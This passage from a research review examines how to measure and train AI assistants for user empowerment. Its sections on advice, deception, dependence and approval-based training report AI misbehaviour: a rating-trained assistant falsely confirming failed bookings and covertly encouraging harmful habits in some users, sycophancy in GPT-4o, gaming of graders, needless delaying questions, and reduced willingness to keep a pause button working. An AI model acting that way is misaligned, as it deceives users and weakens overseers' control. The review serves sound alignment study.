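| Ignores half at random and picks one of the four edits by chance | 0.45 bits | 62.5% |
| Always makes two of the edits and never the other two | 1.58 bits | 50% |

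The last column assumes that she asks for each edit equally often. An assistant that picks edits at random makes the right edit more often than one that randomly returns the letter unchanged, but it has less than half the capacity, because a wrong edit looks just like a requested one. The assistant that permanently refuses two edits has a higher capacity than the one that randomly returns the letter unchanged. Yet a user who wants a translation may never get it from the assistant that refuses two edits, while she can get it from the other by asking again.

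For longer texts, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure of the same kind. For a person's input x and an output y, the human contribution is

$$\phi = \frac{\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y)}{-\log p(y)},$$

where p(y) is the probability that the model would write y without the input. If a poem carries 400 bits of surprise without the prompt and 100 bits with it, the prompt accounts for 300 of the 400 bits, or 75%.

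Xie and colleagues tested this on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They gave language models a full text to polish, a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject. The measured contribution generally fell as the input became less informative. Three annotators compared 1,500 pairs of examples, and their judgements agreed with the measure in 95.93% of cases. Every pair's scores differed by more than 0.1, which made agreement easier.

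This calculation needs the model's output probabilities, which the company running an assistant has. Extending it from a single exchange to the user's empowerment also requires knowing what else she might have written. A researcher can save a conversation, send the assistant many alternative messages from that point and record the replies. This makes influence on the reply by far the easiest of the three definitions to measure.

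Reddy, Levine and Dragan have also used it as a training signal. In *First Contact* (2022), they trained an interface to maximise the mutual information between a user's commands and what happened next. They first checked the measure against existing records from five kinds of task, and in each, the interface with the highest mutual information had also received the most reward. Twelve people then used a mouse whose movements the researchers had distorted. After less than 30 minutes of training with each person, the interface let them reach targets faster than a random interface did. But a random interface is easy to beat, and a person moving a cursor can see at once whether it went where she wanted.

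If a user asks a chatbot about a drug interaction, the reply may depend closely on her question and still be wrong, and she often can't tell. Measuring her influence on the reply also misses wishes she doesn't express. A user who wants sympathy and one who wants advice may both write that their manager criticised them today. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a hundred goals lead people to behave in only two distinguishable ways, observing them can reveal at most one bit about their goals.

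### Influence on the finished work

Measuring a user's influence on a finished document requires a record of her decisions and of the versions that followed. It also requires an estimate of how the document would have turned out if she had decided differently. A researcher could change one decision and let the assistant continue, but someone would have to play the user for the rest of the project.

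This definition identifies some cases where the user has little control. If an assistant writes a ten-page report and asks her only to approve or reject it, her decision carries at most 1 bit. If she chooses among four outlines and then among four versions of each of five sections, her decisions can carry up to 12 bits. But the assistant wrote all the options, and they may make the same argument in different words. The number of bits doesn't show whether she only chose among the options or also decided what they would be.

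*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that when a person delegates a task to an AI, having the final say over whether to use what it made may not give them control over the action it carries out. The paper therefore examines whether users can revise an earlier direction and keep authority over how the assistant executes the task. A count of bits also doesn't measure whether the user understood what she approved.

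### Influence on life after the conversation

The third definition is closest to what people ordinarily mean by empowerment, but its data are the hardest to get. Researchers would have to follow users for weeks or longer, and ideally assign them different assistants at random. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, recommends interviewing users and analysing several sessions together, because effects may compound. It also warns that systems optimised for short-term satisfaction may learn behaviour that undermines long-term empowerment. If so, a measure that stops at the end of the conversation could favour an assistant that leaves users less empowered in the long term.

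Even with good follow-up data, mutual information would be hard to estimate, because it compares what happens after different actions in the same situation, and a person decides only once whether to take a particular job. Researchers would have to pool similar people, who may differ in ways that affect both their actions and their outcomes. For example, users who decide to negotiate their salary might earn more later because they already had a second offer. Unless the recorded state includes that offer, researchers will wrongly attribute its effect to the decision to negotiate. A complete record of a user's later life would also not show which of the outcomes within their reach they cared about.

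### Estimating an agent's influence from text

A method called EELMA already estimates effective empowerment from records of text, though not for users. Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner presented it at ICML 2026 in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. It measures the influence of a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as clicking a link or moving a piece in a game.

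EELMA uses examples of what the agent observed, what it did, and what it observed some random number of steps later. A pretrained text encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A small network compresses each list to 32 numbers. EELMA then estimates the agent's influence from these compressed lists by contrastive learning, much as ESR does for a person.

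Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games where they could calculate an agent's true influence by counting: a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between rods. The estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. An agent had much more influence when it could move the boxes than when it was trapped between immovable ones. When agents had to act without reasoning step by step, their estimated influence fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Across such variations, agents with more influence tended to earn more reward.

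Song and colleagues then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out realistic tasks. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between influence and reward on three of the four sites. A rank correlation across four models without ties cannot fall strictly between 0.8 and 1, so these figures must come from more data points or a different calculation. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. With so few points, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong more than 10% of the time.

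The result is weak partly because influence and success are different things. On the imitation of Reddit, a discussion site, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of tasks, GPT-4o 14% and GPT-4o-mini 5%. Yet o3 had the lowest estimated influence of the three, at 0.39 bits, against 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the imitation site for the real internet in about 40% of its attempts. It failed its tasks but had high estimated influence because it reached many different pages. On the shopping site, influence made no visible difference to reward, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

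A similar failure occurred on τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. For airline requests, larger models had more influence and earned more reward. For retail requests, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smallest models had the most influence. They invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted that variety as influence. A confused user who tries one instruction after another could look empowered for the same reason.

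EELMA did identify one kind of important moment. When an agent had to find a password and log in to a site, entering valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits and entering invalid ones scored −0.094. True influence can't be negative, so the second score is an estimation error, about a third the size of the first score. One possible cause is that EELMA's training objective compares only candidate futures, while ESR's also compares present moments. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the leftover terms may not cancel.

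### From the agent to the user

Measuring a user's influence with EELMA would require reversing the roles, so that the user's messages are the actions and the assistant is part of the environment that responds to them. On τ-bench, by contrast, the customer is part of the agent's environment. The evaluator would also have to choose which later text to predict, such as the next reply or the finished document, and remove the user's own words from it.

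A harder problem is that EELMA learns from hundreds of attempts by the same agent, whereas a chat assistant's records come from many people who behave differently. The measured influence would shrink as the estimator got better at telling users apart, as in the example of four people who each always go to a different room.

Song and colleagues also note that their measure does not capture an agent's indirect influence over what others believe and decide. A user who wants to persuade her landlord or explain a diagnosis to her family needs mostly this kind of influence.

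### Different words for the same thing

People rarely phrase a request the same way twice, and this can ruin an estimate based on counting. Suppose 1,024 users start from the same letter and ask for one of the four edits, each in different words, and no two replies match exactly. A program that compares exact text finds a different reply for every message, so it reports log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. It would report the same if the assistant had ignored everyone. If the users' letters also differ, each situation appears only once in the data and the program reports zero.

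An encoder that recognises paraphrases should help, but the evidence from EELMA is inconsistent. Song and colleagues had a language model reword the descriptions of both games. In their main results, EELMA's average error on the reworded Tower of Hanoi is 0.127 bits, slightly lower than with the original descriptions. In their appendix, its mean estimate for the same reworded puzzle is 0.025 bits, while the true mean is 0.295. If both results cover the same states, the average error must be at least 0.27 bits. They also conclude in the appendix that rewording substantially degraded the estimates. The estimates for the simpler grid stayed close to the true values.

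Users' messages vary far more than reworded game positions. An encoder for dialogue would have to treat "cut this down" and "can you make it shorter?" as the same action, but distinguish "I'll sign" from "I'll sign if they raise the salary". Whoever trains the encoder therefore decides which differences between messages count as influence.

One could instead ask a language model to read the conversation and judge the user's influence. Song and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in their games, and its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high. The test was not quite fair, because they asked the model for a score from 0 to 10 and compared it with true values of a fraction of a bit.

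### Simulated users

Each real conversation happens only once, so researchers often use a language model to play the user and generate as many messages as they need from the same point in a conversation. But effective empowerment depends on how people behave, so a simulation that behaves differently gives a wrong estimate even if the rest of the method is perfect.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They scored similarity to human behaviour and judgements from 0 to 100. The best simulation scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulations were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly adjusted where people would have objected. As a result,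 agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The people were paid to play customers, so they may also have behaved differently from someone whose own flight is at stake.

Differences between simulated and real users would distort a measure of influence. A simulated user who accepts whatever the assistant proposes makes predictable decisions and therefore has almost no effective empowerment, while a real user with the same assistant might object and change the result. A simulated user who states everything in the first message leaves little for later messages to affect.

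The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulations on coding and writing and found a large gap between their range of behaviour and that of real users. Combining pairs with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that researchers who train assistants on simulated conversations still mostly use language models told to play a role, although several studies have found these models poor substitutes for people.

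*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead trains a model on real conversations to predict the user's next message from her general aim and the conversation so far. That is closer to what an empowerment estimate needs. But in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B, a model trained for this purpose, scored 62.0, lower than most of the general-purpose models listed.

### Too little data, and a ceiling on the estimate

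Contrastive learning handles rare situations by generalising from similar ones, but conversations make its matching task too easy. EELMA trains on batches of 256 examples and takes the mismatched futures from other records. If only one conversation in a batch is about a landlord, a model can match it with its continuation by topic alone, without learning what the user's latest message changed.

The batch size also limits how large a contrastive estimate can be. Picking one true future out of 256 gives an estimate of at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If the topic alone brings the model close to that limit, adding the user's message can hardly improve its matching, so training does little to teach the model her influence. Doubling the batch size raises the limit by only one bit. Using mismatched futures from the same point in the same conversation would work better, but real records contain only one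 continuation from each point.

Other estimators face a similar limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound that is reliable for any kind of data cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. Certifying 20 bits takes about a million samples, and 30 bits about a billion. The effect of a choice among four edits could still be measured, but a long message can affect a reply by hundreds of bits. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* recommends using the difference between two estimated entropies, although the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The measure from Xie and colleagues is a difference of this kind, calculated from the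 model's own probabilities, so it avoids much of the problem for influence on the reply.

No estimator can supply an outcome that nobody recorded. *Flipping the Dialogue* points out that people often end a conversation when they have what they wanted. But they also leave when they give up, and the transcript may look the same in both cases.

### What ordinary records can support

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a more modest measurement that needs only two averages. Suppose users have one of N goals, each equally likely. Let P be the share of conversations in which the user achieves her goal, and let K be the average number of the N goals that a conversation satisfies, whether she wanted them or not. Then goal revelation, the number of bits that an observer learns about her goal from what happens, is at least

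$$d\!\left(P\,\Big\|\,\frac{K}{N}\right) = P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}.$$

The formula compares how often users get what they want with how often they would get it by chance. If the assistant obeys all four edit requests, P and K are both 1 and the formula gives the full 2 bits. If it returns the letter unchanged half the time, P and K are both 0.5 and the formula gives 0.60 bits, below the true value of 1. If it always makes a wrong edit, P is 0 and K is 1, but the formula still gives 0.42 bits, so anyone using this measurement has to check that P is higher than chance.

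To calculate P, someone must know what each user wanted and whether she got it, which is easy for four edits but not for a conversation about whether to move to another city. The method also assumes that her goal stays the same, but people often talk to an assistant to work out what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the result for monitoring deployed systems and call it "a measurement, not a training signal", because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable.

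Searches of the preprint literature found no trial of a chat assistant trained to increase its user's empowerment. The closest is the code-completion assistant from Ellis and colleagues, which learned from fixed programs and never held a conversation. Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA's estimates as a training objective for language-model agents but leave this to future work, and EELMA would still measure the agent's influence rather than the user's.

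## What maximising user empowerment would reward in a conversation

Researchers have no chat assistant trained to maximise its user's empowerment to observe, so they have to derive its likely failures from the formulas. These calculations show which behaviour would earn the most reward, but whether an assistant would learn that behaviour also depends on its training data and algorithm.

### Advice

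Suppose a user has to choose one of three pension plans, and users without advice pick each plan equally often. Their effective empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. An assistant then recommends one plan, which 90% of users take, while 5% choose each of the others. Effective empowerment falls to

$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 2\times 0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.57 \text{ bits}.$$

Effective empowerment falls by the same amount whether the assistant recommended the plan that suits the user or the one that pays a commission. Potential empowerment stays at 1.585 bits either way, because she can still choose any plan. Effective empowerment therefore penalises good advice, and potential empowerment fails to detect manipulation. Real users are open to both good advice and manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2025 randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues. According to the trial's title,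 people readily follow personal advice from AI, but it does not improve their well-being.

An assistant that gives neutral facts instead of a recommendation is still penalised if the facts make it obvious which plan suits her, because her choice becomes just as predictable. The same applies to any user who has settled on a goal.

One possible repair uses her informed goal, the plan she would want if she understood all three. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the influence of a person's actions is the sum of goal revelation, which is how much an observer can learn about her goal from the outcome, and a remainder that her goal does not explain, such as noise or indecision. Conditioning the mutual information on her informed goal would keep only the remainder, so the reward should instead be the revelation of her informed goal.

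Suppose each plan is best for a third of users, and they cannot tell which is best without help:

| What the assistant does | Effective empowerment | Revelation of informed goal | Users who get their best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends nothing | 1.585 bits | 0 bits | 33% |
| Recommends each user's best plan | 0.57 bits | 1.02 bits | 90% |
| Recommends the same plan to everyone | 0.57 bits | 0 bits | 33% |
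| Recommends B to users who need A, C to those who need B, and A to those who need C | 0.57 bits | 1.02 bits | 5% |

Revelation distinguishes sound advice from the advice of an assistant paid a commission on one plan. But the assistant in the last row, which systematically misleads everyone, also gets the maximum score, for the same reason that revelation can't be used to detect a rewired interface.

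Scoring attainment works better, but only if the goals are about getting the plan that suits the user. If the goals are instead "have plan A", "have plan B" and "have plan C", persuasion changes which one she pursues but not her ability to attain any of them. Her individual power stays at 1.585 bits, so the measure misses manipulation just as potential empowerment does.

Even then, the individual power formula can reward manipulation. Without advice, a user has a one-third chance of choosing the right plan, whichever plan that is. If the assistant pushes everyone towards plan A, the chance is 0.9 for users who need A and 0.05 for the rest. With ζ = 1, individual power is zero in both cases, but with ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham suggest, it rises from −1.58 to −0.30 bits. The assistant would earn reward for pushing plan A even though no more users get their best plan, because squaring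 the chances favours one reliable goal over three unreliable ones. Rewarding the assistant for the percentage of users who get their best plan would avoid this problem, but calculating that percentage requires knowing which plan is best for each user.

### False beliefs

A deceived user keeps all her options but no longer knows which action produces which outcome. Suppose a tenant can send one of two forms, one that renews her lease and one that ends it, and half of all tenants want to renew. If the assistant lies about which form is which, the form she sends still determines what happens to her lease. Her potential and effective empowerment are both still 1 bit, but she gets the opposite of what she wants.

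Calculating empowerment from her own point of view solves only part of this problem. If she doesn't know what the forms do, her empowerment is zero bits, like that of the person who doesn't know how the two buttons are wired, so the assistant has a reason to explain the forms. But if she believes the lie, she thinks she has full control, and the calculation gives 1 bit again.

Attainment depends on what the tenant would do given her beliefs, and on what would then actually happen. A tenant who knows the truth gets the result she wants every time, one who knows nothing gets it half the time, and one who believes the lie never gets it. An assistant rewarded for attainment would therefore score higher by saying nothing than by lying, and highest by telling her the truth.

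This depends on the assistant having an accurate model of what she understands. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. An assistant that overestimated how well she had followed an explanation would credit itself with giving her power she did not have. They also expect that a machine might do research and report findings that only it can understand. The report would be true, but the machine would gain more power from the findings than the person would.

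Attainment does not rule out every lie either. Suppose a student will give up unless she believes she did well on a practice test. Telling her a false score could improve her chance of passing the real test, and the formula would then reward the lie. The penalty Heitzig and Potham propose for false beliefs would not prevent this, because it covers only what people believe about one another's behaviour.

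### Measuring control over one's own understanding

Another approach is to include a person's understanding in the definition of empowerment. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, define Representational Empowerment as an agent's control over its own internal representations, such as its concepts and its model of what causes what. The inputs to the channel are edits to those representations, and the outputs are the representations that result:

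$$\mathcal{R}_T(z) = \max_{p(u)} I(U;\, Z_T \mid Z_0 = z).$$

Here z is the agent's current representation, U is a sequence of T edits, such as adding, removing or refining a concept, and $Z_T$ is the representation afterwards. The measure is high if the agent can reliably reach many different representations.

This definition does not require any of the representations to be true. A person who could talk herself into any of 16 conspiracy theories would have 4 bits of empowerment. Dai and colleagues therefore add a grounded version, which replaces the final representation with a list of the goals the agent achieves when it plans with that representation and carries out the plan. If ten representations lead the agent to achieve exactly the same goals, choosing among them adds nothing to the grounded measure.

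The grounded version accounts for falsehoods, because plans based on them fail. But it still measures capacity, which counts any difference in results, good or bad. Suppose the tenant understands the forms and can either keep that understanding or adopt the lie. The two choices lead to different results, so she has 1 bit of grounded empowerment, compared with zero if nobody could fool her. In experiments where they could not calculate capacity, Dai and colleagues used a score that avoids this fault. It adds up the improvements in the agent's success at sampled goals and subtracts a penalty for each concept the agent keeps, so it is closer to attainment than to capacity.

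In a test of the idea, 70 people had to work out how changing one flask in a simulated laboratory affected the other flasks. At each step, they chose a scale of two, four or eight levels for observing the effects. Finer scales gave more detail but were noisier. People used the four-level scale most often, for 43% of observations, and its share rose from 35% to 46% over the four tasks. Representational Empowerment predicted their choice of scale better than ordinary empowerment or expected information did, but ordinary empowerment better predicted which flask they changed.

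In simulations of a similar task, agents used each measure for the choice it predicted best. They identified the causal links in new problems with an average accuracy of 0.70 out of 1. Accuracy fell to 0.43 when they chose the scale by expected information instead. Ordinary empowerment always favoured the finest scale, because more levels mean more distinguishable states.

These results bear on assistance only indirectly, because every agent in the study, human or artificial, edited its own representations, and nobody tried to inform or mislead anyone else. To use the measure in a conversation, an assistant would need to know the user's concepts and beliefs, which edits she could make to them, and which goals to test. Missing goals can matter a great deal. One set of puzzles required placing pairs of objects next to each other, but the language model proposing practice goals had never suggested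 one involving two objects. Every method solved fewer than 15% of those puzzles. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji et al.) describes the relationship between representations and empowerment as an open question even for agents acting alone.

### Obedience

User empowerment is highest when the assistant does whatever the user asks, even if the request is harmful. Suppose a user makes 20 kinds of request equally often, and ten of them are harmful. If the assistant obeys them all, each request carries log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits of information about its response. If it answers every harmful request with the same refusal, the average falls to 2.66 bits.

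Refusing harmful requests lowers effective empowerment more when the user makes them more often. For a user who makes harmful requests only 1% of the time, the same policy lowers it by 0.03 bits instead of 1.66. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment would therefore have the strongest reason to obey the users who ask for harm most often. If the score covers only the next reply, the assistant can also recover the lost bits by wording each refusal differently, which doesn't help the user. Refusing ten kinds of knitting question would lower the score as much as refusing ten kinds of harmful request, if the user made them equally often.

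Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon would discourage an assistant from helping with some dangerous requests, because a user who seriously injures herself has fewer options afterwards. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise, but do not prove, that their machine would give a person the means to do something dangerous only if it estimates that she will most probably not harm herself. To discourage harm to other people, the score has to include their empowerment too, since rewarding one user's empowerment can disempower bystanders.

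The more dependable fix is a separate rule about what the assistant may do, with empowerment used only to choose among the permitted actions. *Who's in Charge?* similarly excludes users with malicious intent from its study of disempowerment, arguing that a model should not empower their harmful objectives. It also argues that safety should take priority over empowerment for a user in acute crisis. Such rules require someone to judge which requests are harmful, and measuring empowerment in bits does not help with that.

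### Surplus options and needless questions

Suppose a user asks for a title for her essay. If the assistant offers four, her potential empowerment is 2 bits. Each doubling of the list adds another bit, even if she would never read that far. The longer list is a conversational version of the board of switches that affect nothing she cares about.

Effective empowerment can reward an assistant for withholding its best suggestion. Suppose one of the four titles is so good that 97% of users would choose it, and 1% would choose each of the others. The user's choice then carries only 0.24 bits. If the assistant removes that title and users choose equally often among the other three, her choice carries 1.585 bits, so the assistant earns more reward.

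The same calculation applies to questions. Asking which of two equally attractive fonts to use gives the user a decision worth 1 bit. Asking a user to confirm that they want to delete a folder is worth only 0.08 bits if 99% of users would say yes, even though the question could prevent a serious loss. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment would therefore get more reward for asking about the font, and it could keep getting reward by asking about margins and line spacing.

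Individual power gives better incentives on both points, because it favours limited menus and discounts goals that take longer to reach. If γ is 0.99 and the assistant has a 90% chance of producing what the user wants without asking, a question that takes one step is worthwhile only if the answer raises that chance above about 91%. By contrast, Heitzig and Potham note that a machine maximising channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because capacity doesn't account for human mistakes.

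But their long-term objective also gives the assistant a reason to delay. Once it carries out an irreversible request, the user can no longer change her mind, so asking again preserves her power over the decision for longer. When they calculate how often the assistant asks for confirmation, they set aside this incentive by assuming that it optimises only for the present. They argue that it would eventually obey, since otherwise she could not attain her goal, but an assistant that optimised for the future might ask more often than she would like.

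### Dependence

All of these measures treat control that a user exercises through the assistant as the user's own. Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who empowers a child to make their own decisions. A parent also prepares the child to manage without help, but the reward Myers and colleagues use depends on the person's influence while the assistant is present.

Suppose a user can write 16 kinds of letter alone and 32 with the assistant's help, so her empowerment is 4 bits alone and 5 bits with the assistant. After a year of leaving the writing to the assistant, she can produce 64 kinds with it (6 bits) but only 4 alone (2 bits). A reward based only on her empowerment with the assistant would count this as an improvement.

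Comparing her empowerment with and without the assistant would reveal the loss. But the difference between the two would be a dangerous reward, although it looks like a natural measure of the assistant's contribution. The difference has grown from 1 bit to 4, and two thirds of that growth comes from her losing skills. It would be safer to reward her empowerment with the assistant only if her empowerment without it does not fall.

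Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume a small probability that it will start to act at random or even against people's power. This would give it a reason to maintain their ability to cope. Suppose that, in the letter example, such a failure only means losing the assistant. A machine that averages her empowerment in bits would then keep her independent only if it put the chance of failure above one third. With the more cautious averaging that Heitzig and Potham favour for uncertain futures, and their parameters set to 1, the threshold falls to one in 13, or about 8%. A small probability at each step could add up to that over a long horizon.

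Dependence also weakens human control over the machine. Pausing the machine harms a user more if she has lost her own skills, and in Heitzig and Potham's analysis of shutdown, this makes the machine less likely to leave its pause button working.

Not every lost skill matters, however. *Who's in Charge?* does not count someone who has GPS as disempowered because they can no longer navigate by the stars, since that skill is not essential for seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. Anyone comparing a user's empowerment with and without the assistant must therefore decide which other tools she keeps and which abilities she still needs. They also have to test her without the assistant, because a record of her conversations with the assistant shows only what she can do with its help.

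### Disempowerment in real conversations

Evidence from real users shows which harms a useful score would have to detect, but not what an empowerment reward would do, because the assistants studied were trained in other ways. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic.

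They study situational disempowerment rather than measuring empowerment in bits. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated that potential in the rest from none to severe. Over 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

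Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Counting moderate cases, potential for at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgements. These figures probably understate the harm, because people may never notice it or may not return to mention it.

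Beliefs became distorted mostly through flattery and agreement. Users voiced a suspicion, for example that colleagues were conspiring against them. The assistant confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation. A score for how much users influence the reply would reward this agreement. Suppose half of users claim that a colleague is spying on them and half claim that he is not. An assistant that agrees with everyone gives each user 1 bit of influence over its answer, while one that tells everyone there is no evidence gives them zero.

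Effective empowerment could fall in some of the other harmful cases, but it would not distinguish them from harmless ones. Some users asked for verdicts on their partners and then ended the relationship. Others sent messages exactly as the assistant had written them, and a few later said things like "it wasn't me". If users almost always accept what the assistant proposes, their decisions carry little information, so the score falls. It would fall just as far for users who accept a correct tax calculation. Potential empowerment would not change, since users could always have refused. Attainment would reflect the harm of sending such messages only if the list of goals included something like "say what I really mean" and the assistant could tell whether a message met that goal.

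The users' own ratings would not have corrected the problem. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those with signs that users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only for conversations with signs, often including regret, of distorted value judgements or actions. Asking users later whether they were satisfied would therefore be an unreliable way to learn their informed goals, because people who still believe something false have no reason to complain. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and people who give ratings may differ from other users.

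The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also rose over the year. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new models, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or they may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and whose predictions are used as a reward for training assistants. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting replies this way made little difference to how many were disempowering. They conclude that preference models should explicitly include empowerment as a training signal.

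That would be difficult. When they reviewed their own grader's decisions, they found cases where it had rated identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on those ratings could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

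## Empowerment beside other ways of training assistants

Anyone who trains a conversational assistant has to reward something they can observe or calculate. An empowerment reward requires records of what a person did and what followed, and it measures her influence whether or not she cares about the results. Developers and researchers have also tried rewarding user approval, progress towards a hidden goal, and the outcomes of simulated conversations. They could also have graders score how well replies support human agency, and use those scores as the reward.

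### Approval from users

Approval is the cheapest training signal to collect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat assistants, paid annotators compare replies and the assistant learns to write the kind they prefer. Companies can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Both methods reward whatever pleases the person judging. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant can fool annotators, and that rewarding one reply at a time discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant.

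Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how training on user ratings changes an assistant's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In one setting, the user asks for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often told users that the booking had succeeded, or raised doubts about whether they should travel at all.

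An empowerment reward would discourage this lie only if it measured the user's influence far enough into the future. Her choice of flight no longer affects where she goes, so her influence on her journey is zero. But her choice still determines which false confirmation she receives, so the lying assistant would get the maximum score if the reward measured only her influence on the reply.

In Williams and colleagues' therapy simulation, only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful habits, such as drug use. The assistant also learned to encourage those users while giving the rest sound advice, which makes the harm hard to find. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none of these users. The assistant scored no differently from the original model on public tests for flattery and toxic language.

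Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, and neither worked reliably. First, they added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This improved scores on the public tests but did little to reduce the harm. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead.

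All of these users were language models. But Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead human evaluators.

A similar problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained of flattery. According to the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because users in trials had rated it well. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the flattery. Willison (2025) quotes it as saying it believed these changes had together weakened its primary reward signal.

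Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The flattery was also milder than the targeted manipulation in the simulations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may not be enough, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could disempower users received higher ratings than average.

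### Inferring a hidden goal

An assistance game rewards results instead of ratings. In the Minecraft game from Laidlaw and colleagues, each correct change to a block earned one point and each incorrect change lost one, judged against a house that the assistant could not see. Convincing the builder that a wall was finished would earn nothing. But the training program needs access to the goal to award the points.

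The neural network has four outputs: the assistant's next action, the reward likely to follow, the type of block that belongs in each position, and the builder's next action. The last two let the assistant search ahead without being told the goal or the builder's plans.

This search depends on how well the simulated builder resembles a person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. Programs that only maximised the score finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, and programs that only imitated recorded players finished about 9%. People finished 25%. The closest match combined imitation with planning and finished 26%. The recordings came from five people over 18 sessions, so even this simulation may miss many ways of building.

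Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant to predict the builder's next moves and to act only when it was confident. Ellis and colleagues use nearly the same rule for code completion. With the more realistic simulated builder, the cautious assistant built 2.3% of the house and saved about 5 of the builder's 245 actions, while the assistance-game assistant built 26% and saved about 65. Acting only when confident avoided mistakes but helped little in this setting, perhaps because few individual moves were predictable without an estimate of the whole house.

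People gave the assistance-game assistant an average of 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness. They gave 1.7 to an assistant that imitated an expert helper and 4.0 to a human expert.

The choice of reward still matters when the goal is known. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, to reduce noise during training. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. An empowerment term would penalize such interference, because stopping the person from building reduces their influence.

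Laidlaw and colleagues sketch but have not tested a version for chat. Messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation completed the task. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests that the user cannot see, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs she has not noticed.

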